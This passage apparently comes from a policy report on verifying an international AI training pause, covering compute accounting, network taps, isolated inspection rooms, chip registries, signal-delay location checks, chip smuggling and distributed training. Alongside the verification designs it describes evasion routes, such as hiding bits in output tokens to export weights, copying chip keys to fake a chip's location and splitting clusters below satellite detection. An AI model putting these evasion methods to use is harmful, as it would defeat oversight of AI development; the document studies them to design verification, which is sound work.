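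Under a capped pause, some training is legal, so finding a training step in a sample doesn't prove a violation, which depends on the total compute used. Scher and Thiergart propose a method they call compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of everything the chips have done, the inspectors verify it, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 hours on one H100 at the same utilization, so the unexplained time must total less than that.

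### Keeping the record complete

The most thorough record would include all the traffic between the chips, but making it would require many servers. Amodo Design tested how fast an ordinary 32-core server could fingerprint traffic arriving over a 400-gigabit link. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which is realistic for most traffic, but not when they were 64 bytes, the smallest size. A specialized Nvidia network processor reached only 162 gigabits a second. Each link would therefore need roughly one ordinary server. In many AI clusters every chip has its own connection of about this speed, so a full record of a 100,000-chip site could take about 100,000 servers.

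*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the lines between the data center and the outside world. It assumes that each chip produces up to 2,000 tokens a second and that software wraps each token in about 200 bytes. A site with 200,000 chips would then send out about 640 gigabits a second at full capacity, which two 400-gigabit links could carry. Real traffic includes much besides answers to customers, and nobody has published a good breakdown of it.

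Taps at the boundary are meant to stop the results of a hidden computation from getting out, not to prevent the computation itself. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, which is hard to get past someone who can ask for an explanation of any outgoing data. But the first version of the system would have a leak. If inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they rerun a job, an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips at full output, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to export a terabyte in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues call this the worst case and the largest remaining gap by far. Exact reruns would nearly close the gap, which is another reason to want them.

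Some results are small enough to escape anyway. A hidden program might do AI research inside the building and send out only a short description of what it found. To guard against this, inspectors need the accounting of chip-hours, and they could also wipe the machines. They would fill all the memory with random numbers and then demand randomly chosen pieces back under a time limit, which leaves no room for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks. Amodo has begun early-stage experiments with this method.

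The scheme also fails if the owner has another way to communicate with the machines, such as radio or signals sent along the power lines. Cankaya asks for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, along with filters and jamming. The aim is to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, since eliminating them is probably impossible. Sending a terabyte at that speed would take 250 years. These measures need guards, fences and a building with few entrances, which are much easier to provide at a handful of large sites than at thousands of small ones.

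### Limiting the links between servers

Restricting the links between chips, an option in the MIRI draft, is cruder but requires no access to the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to give a group of, for example, 128 chips fast links to each other and only a slow outside connection, which can carry text but not gradients.

On the same token figures, 128 chips would need about 410 megabits a second to serve customers. Sending one set of gradients for Llama 3.1-405B at that speed would take more than four hours, compared with 16 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, and 10,000 such exchanges would take five years. Distributed training methods exchange much less data, so the real margin is smaller.

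The size of the permitted group also matters. A group of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months without using the slow connection for training. It would need about 62 years to reach 10^26. Limiting the links between groups is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a cap near today's frontier, but under the MIRI draft the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need to check the work inside them.

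A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so limiting communication is a less effective way to enforce a rule against training. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pretraining and acknowledged that agreements might later have to cover the stages after it. The best reply is to combine communication limits with reruns. If a pause permits only listed models, inspectors can repeat a sample of the site's work with the listed weights, and if the site has changed its model, its outputs will differ from theirs. Verification then depends again on the recording and sampling scheme, which is less developed than the communication limits.

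### Protecting the owner's secrets

Owners have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their computers, which hold model weights, training methods, customers' data and, in some cases, military plans. A thief who copied the weights would also spread the capability the pause was meant to contain. Harack and colleagues regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

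In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave the owner's building, even in encrypted form. The isolated room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data and run the same checks. Nothing leaves the room unless their results match, and then only an output in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as a list of the hashes that passed. Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar device, which measures a warhead and shows only whether it passed.

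The inspectors' equipment could be used to spy on the owner, so the owner gets a copy of every signal it sends and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the signal contains nothing else. The signal then goes through the owner's transmitter, which sends it on at fixed intervals so that the equipment can't encode a message in tiny delays. Since the inspectors don't trust the owner's transmitter either, another splitter lets them compare what went in with what came out.

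In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side has its own processors and trusts only those, so the two sides don't have to agree on a trustworthy chip. This matters because researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as glass splitters, that either side can examine. When the system needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the machine combines the two so that neither side controls the outcome.

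A device in the isolated room could still send one bit of information by deliberately failing, so the two sides would have to limit how many failures they tolerate. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits might matter, because the room handles weights and customer data in readable form.

Proposals also differ on where the room should be. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data center and consider, among other options, putting it on neutral ground. A single shared center is easier to guard than a room at every site, but the owners would have to send their secrets to it. Cankaya leans toward a room in each building.

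Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the room. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. In one demonstration, proving that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one A100 chip. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could check about 11,000 requests a day. For a site with 200,000 chips, a day without a failed proof would show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.028 percent of the inference broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, the same assurance would take about ten times as many chips. The proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, so Cankaya treats them as a backup in case they mature.

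Military sites are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. They advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where they can, so that inspectors never have to enter a base to reach the chips. This helps more with future sites than with existing ones. A challenge inspection of a military building would be harder still, because the privacy-preserving designs protect data, while the appearance of the equipment may itself be secret. The host could cover anything unrelated to AI, but the inspectors would then be unsure what was under the covers.

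### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues organize the available methods into six layers. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, and they considered only computing that uses thousands of chips over several months, roughly the scale of a large training run.

| Layer | What it does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Most detailed view of the work | Untrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
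| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use show whether the declared work adds up | Can fit existing chips | Needs trusted machines for reruns |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
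| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | May not need consent | Hard for third parties to confirm |

In their view, each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully built, and each could catch violations that the others missed. If each of the six layers had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98 percent chance of catching it. But the layers are largely, not completely, independent. A government that confined a project to a few loyal people could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews, and would also make foreign agents' work harder.

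The three technical layers are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The missing pieces include tamper-proof enclosures for servers, small trusted clusters for the reruns, and software that can show from network data that a cluster ran only the declared job. Work on the sensors continues. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 is consistent with the work its owner declares.

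Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about how long this will take. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort, and elsewhere they say "a few years". The estimate covers both special-purpose hardware in the data centers and the mutually verified center. It is an expert judgment and depends on a commitment that governments have not made. However, it rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that small data centers will be able to jointly train large models with little loss of efficiency.

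Engineers have started to build parts of the system. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, then described two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so Lucid's project is more informative for a skeptical government.

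Amodo described both as work in progress and gave no results. The evidence so far covers only individual components. An ordinary server can fingerprint a fast link under realistic conditions, and a rerun can reproduce a small model's inference exactly. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their gateway in software, at about 39 megabits a second, and acknowledge that the design still needs hardware testing. They think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Verifying Colossus 2 would be much harder than a demonstration on one server, because the taps, guards and isolated rooms would all have to work at once against an owner backed by a government.

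If a pause began now, governments would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. Better tools would let them turn the data centers back on. This seems right for any site whose owner the inspectors do not trust.

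## Counting chips and reporting where they are

Inspectors can check a site's work only if they know the site exists, and satellite searches become unreliable for buildings that draw less than about 10 MW. Another way to look for hidden computing power is to start from chip production. If a verifying body knows how many AI chips companies have made and can find nearly all of them, missing a building in a satellite search matters much less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding hidden computing power as a separate task from checking known sites, and includes in it both hidden data centers and large collections of chips scattered over many places.

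### The chip balance

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips scrapped

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium and uranium and call the result "material unaccounted for". Chips are easier to count in one respect, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while plutonium sticks to pipes and every weighing has some error. An exact count of chips is therefore possible in principle, and errors come from gaps in the records.

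Small errors in the data can still make the estimate of missing chips badly wrong, because the estimate is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose companies have made 20 million H100-equivalents, inspectors find 19.2 million and owners have scrapped 0.5 million. That leaves 300,000 unaccounted for. A 2 percent error in the production figure could raise the result to 700,000 or push it below zero.

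The best public figures for the number of chips made are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of its 90 percent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least certain for Amazon. The counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies. A verifying body would need much better numbers, but it could ask the makers for their internal accounts, which Epoch AI cannot do.

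Inspectors who visited only working data centers would miss chips that had been sold but were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. It got the second figure by assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. If that is roughly right, a fifth of the world's AI computing power was in storage, in transit or in unfinished data centers. An agreement would have to make owners declare these chips too.

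Scrapped chips are hard to check. At the repair rates used earlier, a site with 100,000 chips replaces about 1,750 a year. Across 20 million chips, owners would report about 350,000 broken each year. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because it thinks they probably have only a small effect on the total stock, but a verifying body could not ignore them, because even a small share of the stock is a lot of chips.

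A chip registry would keep the balance up to date. The maker would enter each chip's serial number as it left the factory, and the buyer and seller would both report every later sale. If a seller reported a sale that no buyer confirmed, inspectors would know which chip to ask about. The registry has to follow individual chips as well as clusters, since the MIRI draft lets anyone hold up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them. Rahman recommends combining chip tracking with forensic accounting, which can show that a company paid for hardware it never declared.

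### Few makers and few owners

Concentrated manufacturing makes the first line of the balance much easier to fill in. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
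| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Two companies therefore shipped 87 percent of the computing power in the table. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its production records would provide an independent check on what the designers report. A designer that wanted to understate its output would need TSMC to falsify its records too.

Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This is some of the best evidence that concentration helps verification. Epoch AI's satellite database covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, but these five companies could supply many of the missing addresses from their own records. Scher and Thiergart say that keeping chips in few countries, for example through export controls, also reduces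 the number of governments whose cooperation is needed.

The remaining 29 percent came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Much of this was also in large data centers, such as SpaceXAI's, and would be easy to find. But it included chips belonging to universities, smaller cloud companies, governments and private firms, and nobody has published a full list of those chips.

### Where the records are weak

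The first gap is chips sold before 2022, including early A100s, which Epoch AI's Nvidia figures leave out. These older chips perform about a third as many operations per second as an H100, so they add little to the world total. But Rahman finds that the A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is often the best choice for someone evading a limit on computing speed, because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Such a chip may have changed hands several times, and the maker would know only the first buyer.

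Smuggling is clear evidence that chips escape existing controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, which, if true, means that chips can be smuggled even when their maker follows the law.

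In March, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and other AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that draws on NBC. At the price Scher and colleagues use, $500,000 for 16 H100s, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s. Running for a year at 40 percent utilization, they could perform 10^27 operations, twice as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. The charges are allegations, and some of the money may have bought other equipment, but a single group of smugglers may have moved enough chips to matter for a pause.

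Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but many may be running in ordinary Chinese data centers that the Chinese government could declare. It would be more willing to declare them if the agreement promised not to punish anyone for how the chips got there. Smuggling is therefore better evidence of how poorly one country's records track its exports than of how many chips a count by both countries would miss.

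Production inside China is a more serious problem, because a government that wanted a secret cluster could take chips from its own factories before anyone registered them. If Epoch AI's usual margin of error applies to Huawei's 132,000 H100-equivalents, the true figure for that quarter could be between 88,000 and 198,000. Huawei is the only Chinese company among the five chipmakers in the count. Inspectors at the factories could record future production, but they would have to reconstruct past production from accounts, equipment purchases and employees' recollections. Tighter export controls would probably make Chinese production a larger part of the balance, because Chinese companies would have to rely more on domestic chips.

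### Finding a chip by the speed of its answer

A registry records where an owner says a chip is. Location verification checks the claim from a distance, and the best-known method uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from a device holding that key, and measures how long the answer took.
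4. Half of that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the greatest distance at which the device could be.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the device is within 150 km of the server. Signals in glass fiber travel about two-thirds as fast, which reduces the distance to about 100 km. An inspector should use the 150 km figure if the owner might have a radio link, because radio waves travel through air at nearly the speed of light.

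An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't send it faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. For example, the nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 km away and can't be in China. If it takes 30 milliseconds, it might be in China, or it might be nearby on a slow connection. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

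In practice, the accuracy is much worse than the physics allows. Signals don't follow straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If the inspectors allow too much time for signing, a distant chip could pass as a near one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometers, enough for a city and its suburbs.

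For export controls, locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually good enough, because the main concern is which country it is in. To verify a pause, inspectors would want to know whether a chip is inside the declared data center or in an unmarked building across town, which signal delay can't determine. Signal delay can still show that a chip has left the region, and the check can be repeated every day without sending anyone to the site. Scher and Thiergart consider the coarseness a partial advantage, since an owner can show a chip's general location without revealing exactly where it is.

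A successful location check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip or for what. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers work remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such chips could pass every location check. During a pause, inspectors would have to verify workloads at the site to find forbidden work.

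The most direct deception is to copy the secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem, because a small device with the key could answer from near the server while the real chip worked somewhere else. An owner could also tamper with the software that passes messages to the chip, or with the server and its clock. Protecting against all this requires chips that resist physical attack and servers that both sides trust.

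A chip that stops responding may be broken, unplugged, behind a failed network connection or in a secret cluster. At the same replacement rate, even an honest owner of 100,000 chips would have about five more stop responding each day. The check therefore needs a rule that the owner must produce any unresponsive chip within a few days, whether or not it still works. Even with this rule, the check can't find a chip that was never in the registry.

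### Which chips can do it now

Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia introduced in 2025, is the closest thing to a working system. A small program that the chips' owner installs on each server reports the chips' power use, temperature and faults to Nvidia. On newer chips, the program also performs attestation, in which the chip measures its own configuration and signs the result with a built-in certificate, and an Nvidia service compares the result with the correct values. The Decoder reported that the service locates chips by measuring the communication delay to Nvidia's servers and does not use GPS.

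Nvidia lists three generations of chips that work with Fleet Intelligence, and only two of them support attestation:

| Nvidia generation | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere, including the A100 | Not listed | No |
| Hopper, including the H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The system therefore does not cover the A100s that Rahman considers well suited to evasion. For an H100, inspectors would have to trust reports from a computer the owner controls, without a signed check that nobody has altered the chip's configuration.

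Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. According to Voltgrid News, the company gave no starting date. Customers could use the service to show American export officials what chips they have and where, and Nvidia would continue its own visits to customers' sites. Nvidia said that the service covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if each of those equaled 2.5 H100s, they would be little more than 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

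Nvidia's tool also does not work on chips from other makers, which supplied about a third of the computing power in the table of shipments. China is unlikely to accept a check whose software, keys and servers all belong to an American company. Tom's Hardware reported that China's main cybersecurity regulator had already summoned Nvidia for questioning because it was concerned about such functions. A system for a joint pause would need open designs and servers run by both sides, so Fleet Intelligence is evidence that the technique works, but the product is not ready for that use.

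### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, a group of American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. Foster's account is more believable because Nvidia has decided to require some customers to use its own tool.

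In July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described his approval as the last one needed to attach them. At that point, Congress had not passed the combined bill, and its wording could still change.

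The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March is a fairly weak tool for verifying a pause. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department may choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits, and any one would satisfy the law. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection seems sound, since a thousand chips fill only 14 racks, which an owner could move before an announced audit.

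A larger limitation is that the Act applies only to chips that companies export to a foreign country or transfer within one. Most of the largest data centers are in the United States and would be exempt, but China would certainly want a pause to cover them. A chip already abroad when the rule took effect would seem to come under it only if someone moved it or passed it on. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measures, as wanting exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". That is a reasonable aim for export control, but verifying a pause would require knowing which building each chip is in.

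Other American rules focus on the places through which chips are diverted. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a server supplier who worries about delays for honest customers in Malaysia but would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. This suggests that sellers could spread location checks without an international agreement by making them a condition of buying the best chips. That condition would have less influence on owners who already have the chips they need.

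### Old chips and a fresh start

A software update can't add a full location check to most older chips. The check depends on a secret key that even the chip's owner can't read, and the maker has to build protected storage for that key into the hardware. If an older chip keeps its key in ordinary memory, the owner can copy it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore warns that states that want to rely on features built into chips may have to replace insecure ones.

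Scher and Thiergart mention adding a second processor beside an existing chip to answer the location checks. This would work with old hardware, but the answer would show only where the second processor was, so inspectors would also need a sealed enclosure that held the processor and chip together and revealed any attempt to separate them. Installing these on every server would take about as much access as counting the chips by hand.

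Chips sold in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's computing power. If the market kept growing and new chips had built-in location checks, older chips without them would make up only a small part of that power after two or three years. A pause that also limited chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would keep the older chips important for longer.

The alternative is to gather existing chips into monitored sites when a pause begins. Scher and Thiergart list this among the preparations governments should start early. Inspectors would record and seal the chips on arrival, as in a routine inspection. After that, they would mainly need to check whether any had left, which is much easier than locating every chip in the world. The method works for older chips, such as an A100 from 2020, as well as new ones, and it doesn't need a secret key.

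Gathering the chips also makes violations easier to prove. If the law allows large groups of AI chips only at registered sites, an unregistered cluster is a violation even if its owner has erased every record of how it was used. An informant would only need to report that the cluster exists.

Moving chips is easier than building the data centers that hold them. If a pause shuts the chips down, they can sit in a guarded warehouse without power or cooling. If they keep serving users, a million H100-equivalents would need about 880 MW at the ratio used earlier, so governments would have to find space in existing sites. The plan is weakest before the collection starts, because announcing it would give owners a reason to hide some chips first. Governments would therefore need to freeze transfers and copy the sales records before the announcement. Even then, they would collect only the chips that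 owners surrender or that they can trace through the records. A government cheating on its own agreement might help to falsify both the surrender and the records.

### What 1 percent could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers. The remaining 1 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000. At 40 percent utilization, each performs about 1.25×10^22 operations in a year. Together they could perform 2.5×10^27 in a year, five times as many as training Grok 4 took and about as many as the frontier training run assumed earlier. Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, but measuring by 16-bit speed gives a similar total for most chips. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could perform up to twice as many operations.

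Two hundred thousand H100-equivalents in one place would draw about 176 MW, and satellites would have a good chance of finding them. To keep each building near the suggested detection limit of 10 MW, the owner would have to divide the chips among about 20 buildings. Training one model across 20 buildings is harder than training it in one, but the owner might not need to. A single building with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 1.2×10^26 operations in a year, which is more than 100 times the MIRI draft's cap.

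One can also start from the cap and calculate how accurate the chip balance would have to be. The last column uses a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. This is a rough projection from the 4.5 million shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and it assumes that quarterly additions kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the period since 2024.

| Training run finished in a year | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20 million (end of 2025) | Share of 50 million (end of 2026) |
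|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.0004% | 0.00016% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 0.04% | 0.016% |
| 2.5×10^27 FLOP | 200,000 | 1% | 0.4% |

No count of past sales will be accurate to four parts in a million, so the chip balance can't show that nobody has enough chips to break the strictest cap. It could plausibly show that nobody has enough for a secret training run at today's frontier, if inspectors had access to the chipmakers' books and to the Chinese factories. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.04 percent of the chips. A registry that tracked new chips from the factory might be that complete, but more than 0.04 percent of the older chips are probably already unaccounted for.

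The table also weakens the argument that large data centers make a pause verifiable. The share of chips in large sites can stay at 99 percent while the number outside them grows from 200,000 to 500,000 in a year, and those 500,000 could perform 6.2×10^27 operations the following year. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the capability of the missing 1 percent would grow more than sevenfold annually. Halting training wouldn't keep the number of missing chips from rising if factories kept making them. Governments would also have to limit production, or reduce the percentage that goes missing as fast as the total increases.

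## Whether distributed training removes the advantage

If 1 percent of the world's AI chips are missing from the records, the danger depends partly on whether their owners can use them together. Satellites would probably detect 200,000 chips in one building. The same chips spread across thousands of small rooms would be nearly impossible to find from outside, but they would be of little use for a large training run if the chips in each room had to work separately. But since 2023, researchers have made distributed training practical over much slower connections than those inside a data center.

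### Linked campuses and small nodes

"Distributed training" can mean that a company joins several large data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables, or that the owners of many small nodes cooperate over ordinary internet connections. Only small nodes would help anyone hide a training run that violates a pause.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across data centers at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of cable would connect them. The run would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Each training step would last about five seconds, and the sites would have to exchange gradients in a quarter of a second, which would require links with 30 times the capacity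 of a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

Splitting up a campus in this way doesn't hide it. The smallest site would still draw 300 MW, three times the size at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking American data centers, and observers would have 23 chances to find a site instead of one. They could also look for the cable trenches. Companies already train models across several data centers, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

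Kryś and colleagues want to reserve "distributed" for runs that one organization coordinates and "decentralized" for runs in which a community contributes the chips. This distinction is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but for verifying a pause, the size of the sites matters more than who owns them. A government that secretly ran thousands of small nodes would be doing distributed training by their definition, but its nodes would be as hard to detect as those of volunteers.

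### Training with little communication

Conventional training is far too slow over a household connection because the nodes have to exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

Low-communication methods, of which Google DeepMind's DiLoCo is the best known, make the exchanges much rarer:

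1. Every node starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
4. The nodes average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and begin again from the result.

With M nodes, the simplest version of the update is

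new weights = old weights − (1/M) × Σ (old weights − weights at node m)

which is the same as averaging the copies. In practice, developers often add momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into the next one. Communication falls about H-fold, because the nodes exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step. Epoch AI notes that the developers of DiLoCo went as high as 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

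Compression reduces the traffic further. When volunteers trained the model Covenant-72B over the internet, each node sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 weights. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its size and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072. This 146-fold reduction shrank one update from about 290 gigabytes to 2. The nodes kept the changes they had not sent and added them to later updates. They also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so the total reduction was more than 4,000-fold.

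These methods use computation less efficiently because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman in effect compares the copies to two hikers descending parallel valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them. The inefficiency grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which going from one node to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase lost the same fraction, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as many operations as a single data center to train an equally good model.

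Memory is another constraint, since each node has to hold a complete copy of the model. Developers can avoid this by giving each node only some of the model's layers, but then the nodes must pass intermediate results to each other during every training step. This communication is less of a problem for larger models, because doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the computation in each one but only doubles the data passed between them.

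Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining. Most of the computation is inference, in which the model generates many attempted answers that a smaller group of chips then uses to update its weights. The nodes that generate the answers can use a version of the model a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the startup Prime Intellect, these nodes did four times as much computation as the nodes that updated the weights.

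### The record so far

The table lists notable training runs conducted over the internet. The FLOP figures for the last two are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per weight per training token.

| Run | Weights | Training data (tokens) | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | About 20 nodes at a time, with at least 8 B200 chips each |
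| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | 48 single chips in five data centers |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards |

Covenant-72B used by far the most computation of the four, but only half the MIRI draft's cap on new models and about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, put the number of chips at about 160, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

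The method worked well at this size. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each round had 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023 scored 65.6 percent after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The two developers used different data, so the scores can't show how much training over the internet reduced quality.

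Covenant-72B doesn't show that anyone could do distributed training secretly. Its participants coordinated through a public blockchain and exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service. Each node was also equivalent to at least 18 H100s, slightly above the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16.

Since then, developers have tried larger models or weaker hardware, but they have not matched its total computation. Orion-100B had more weights, but Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the run as a test of whether the system worked. Its developers stopped it after about two days to save money. The company 0G claims to have trained a 107-billion-weight model in 2025. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much bigger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B.

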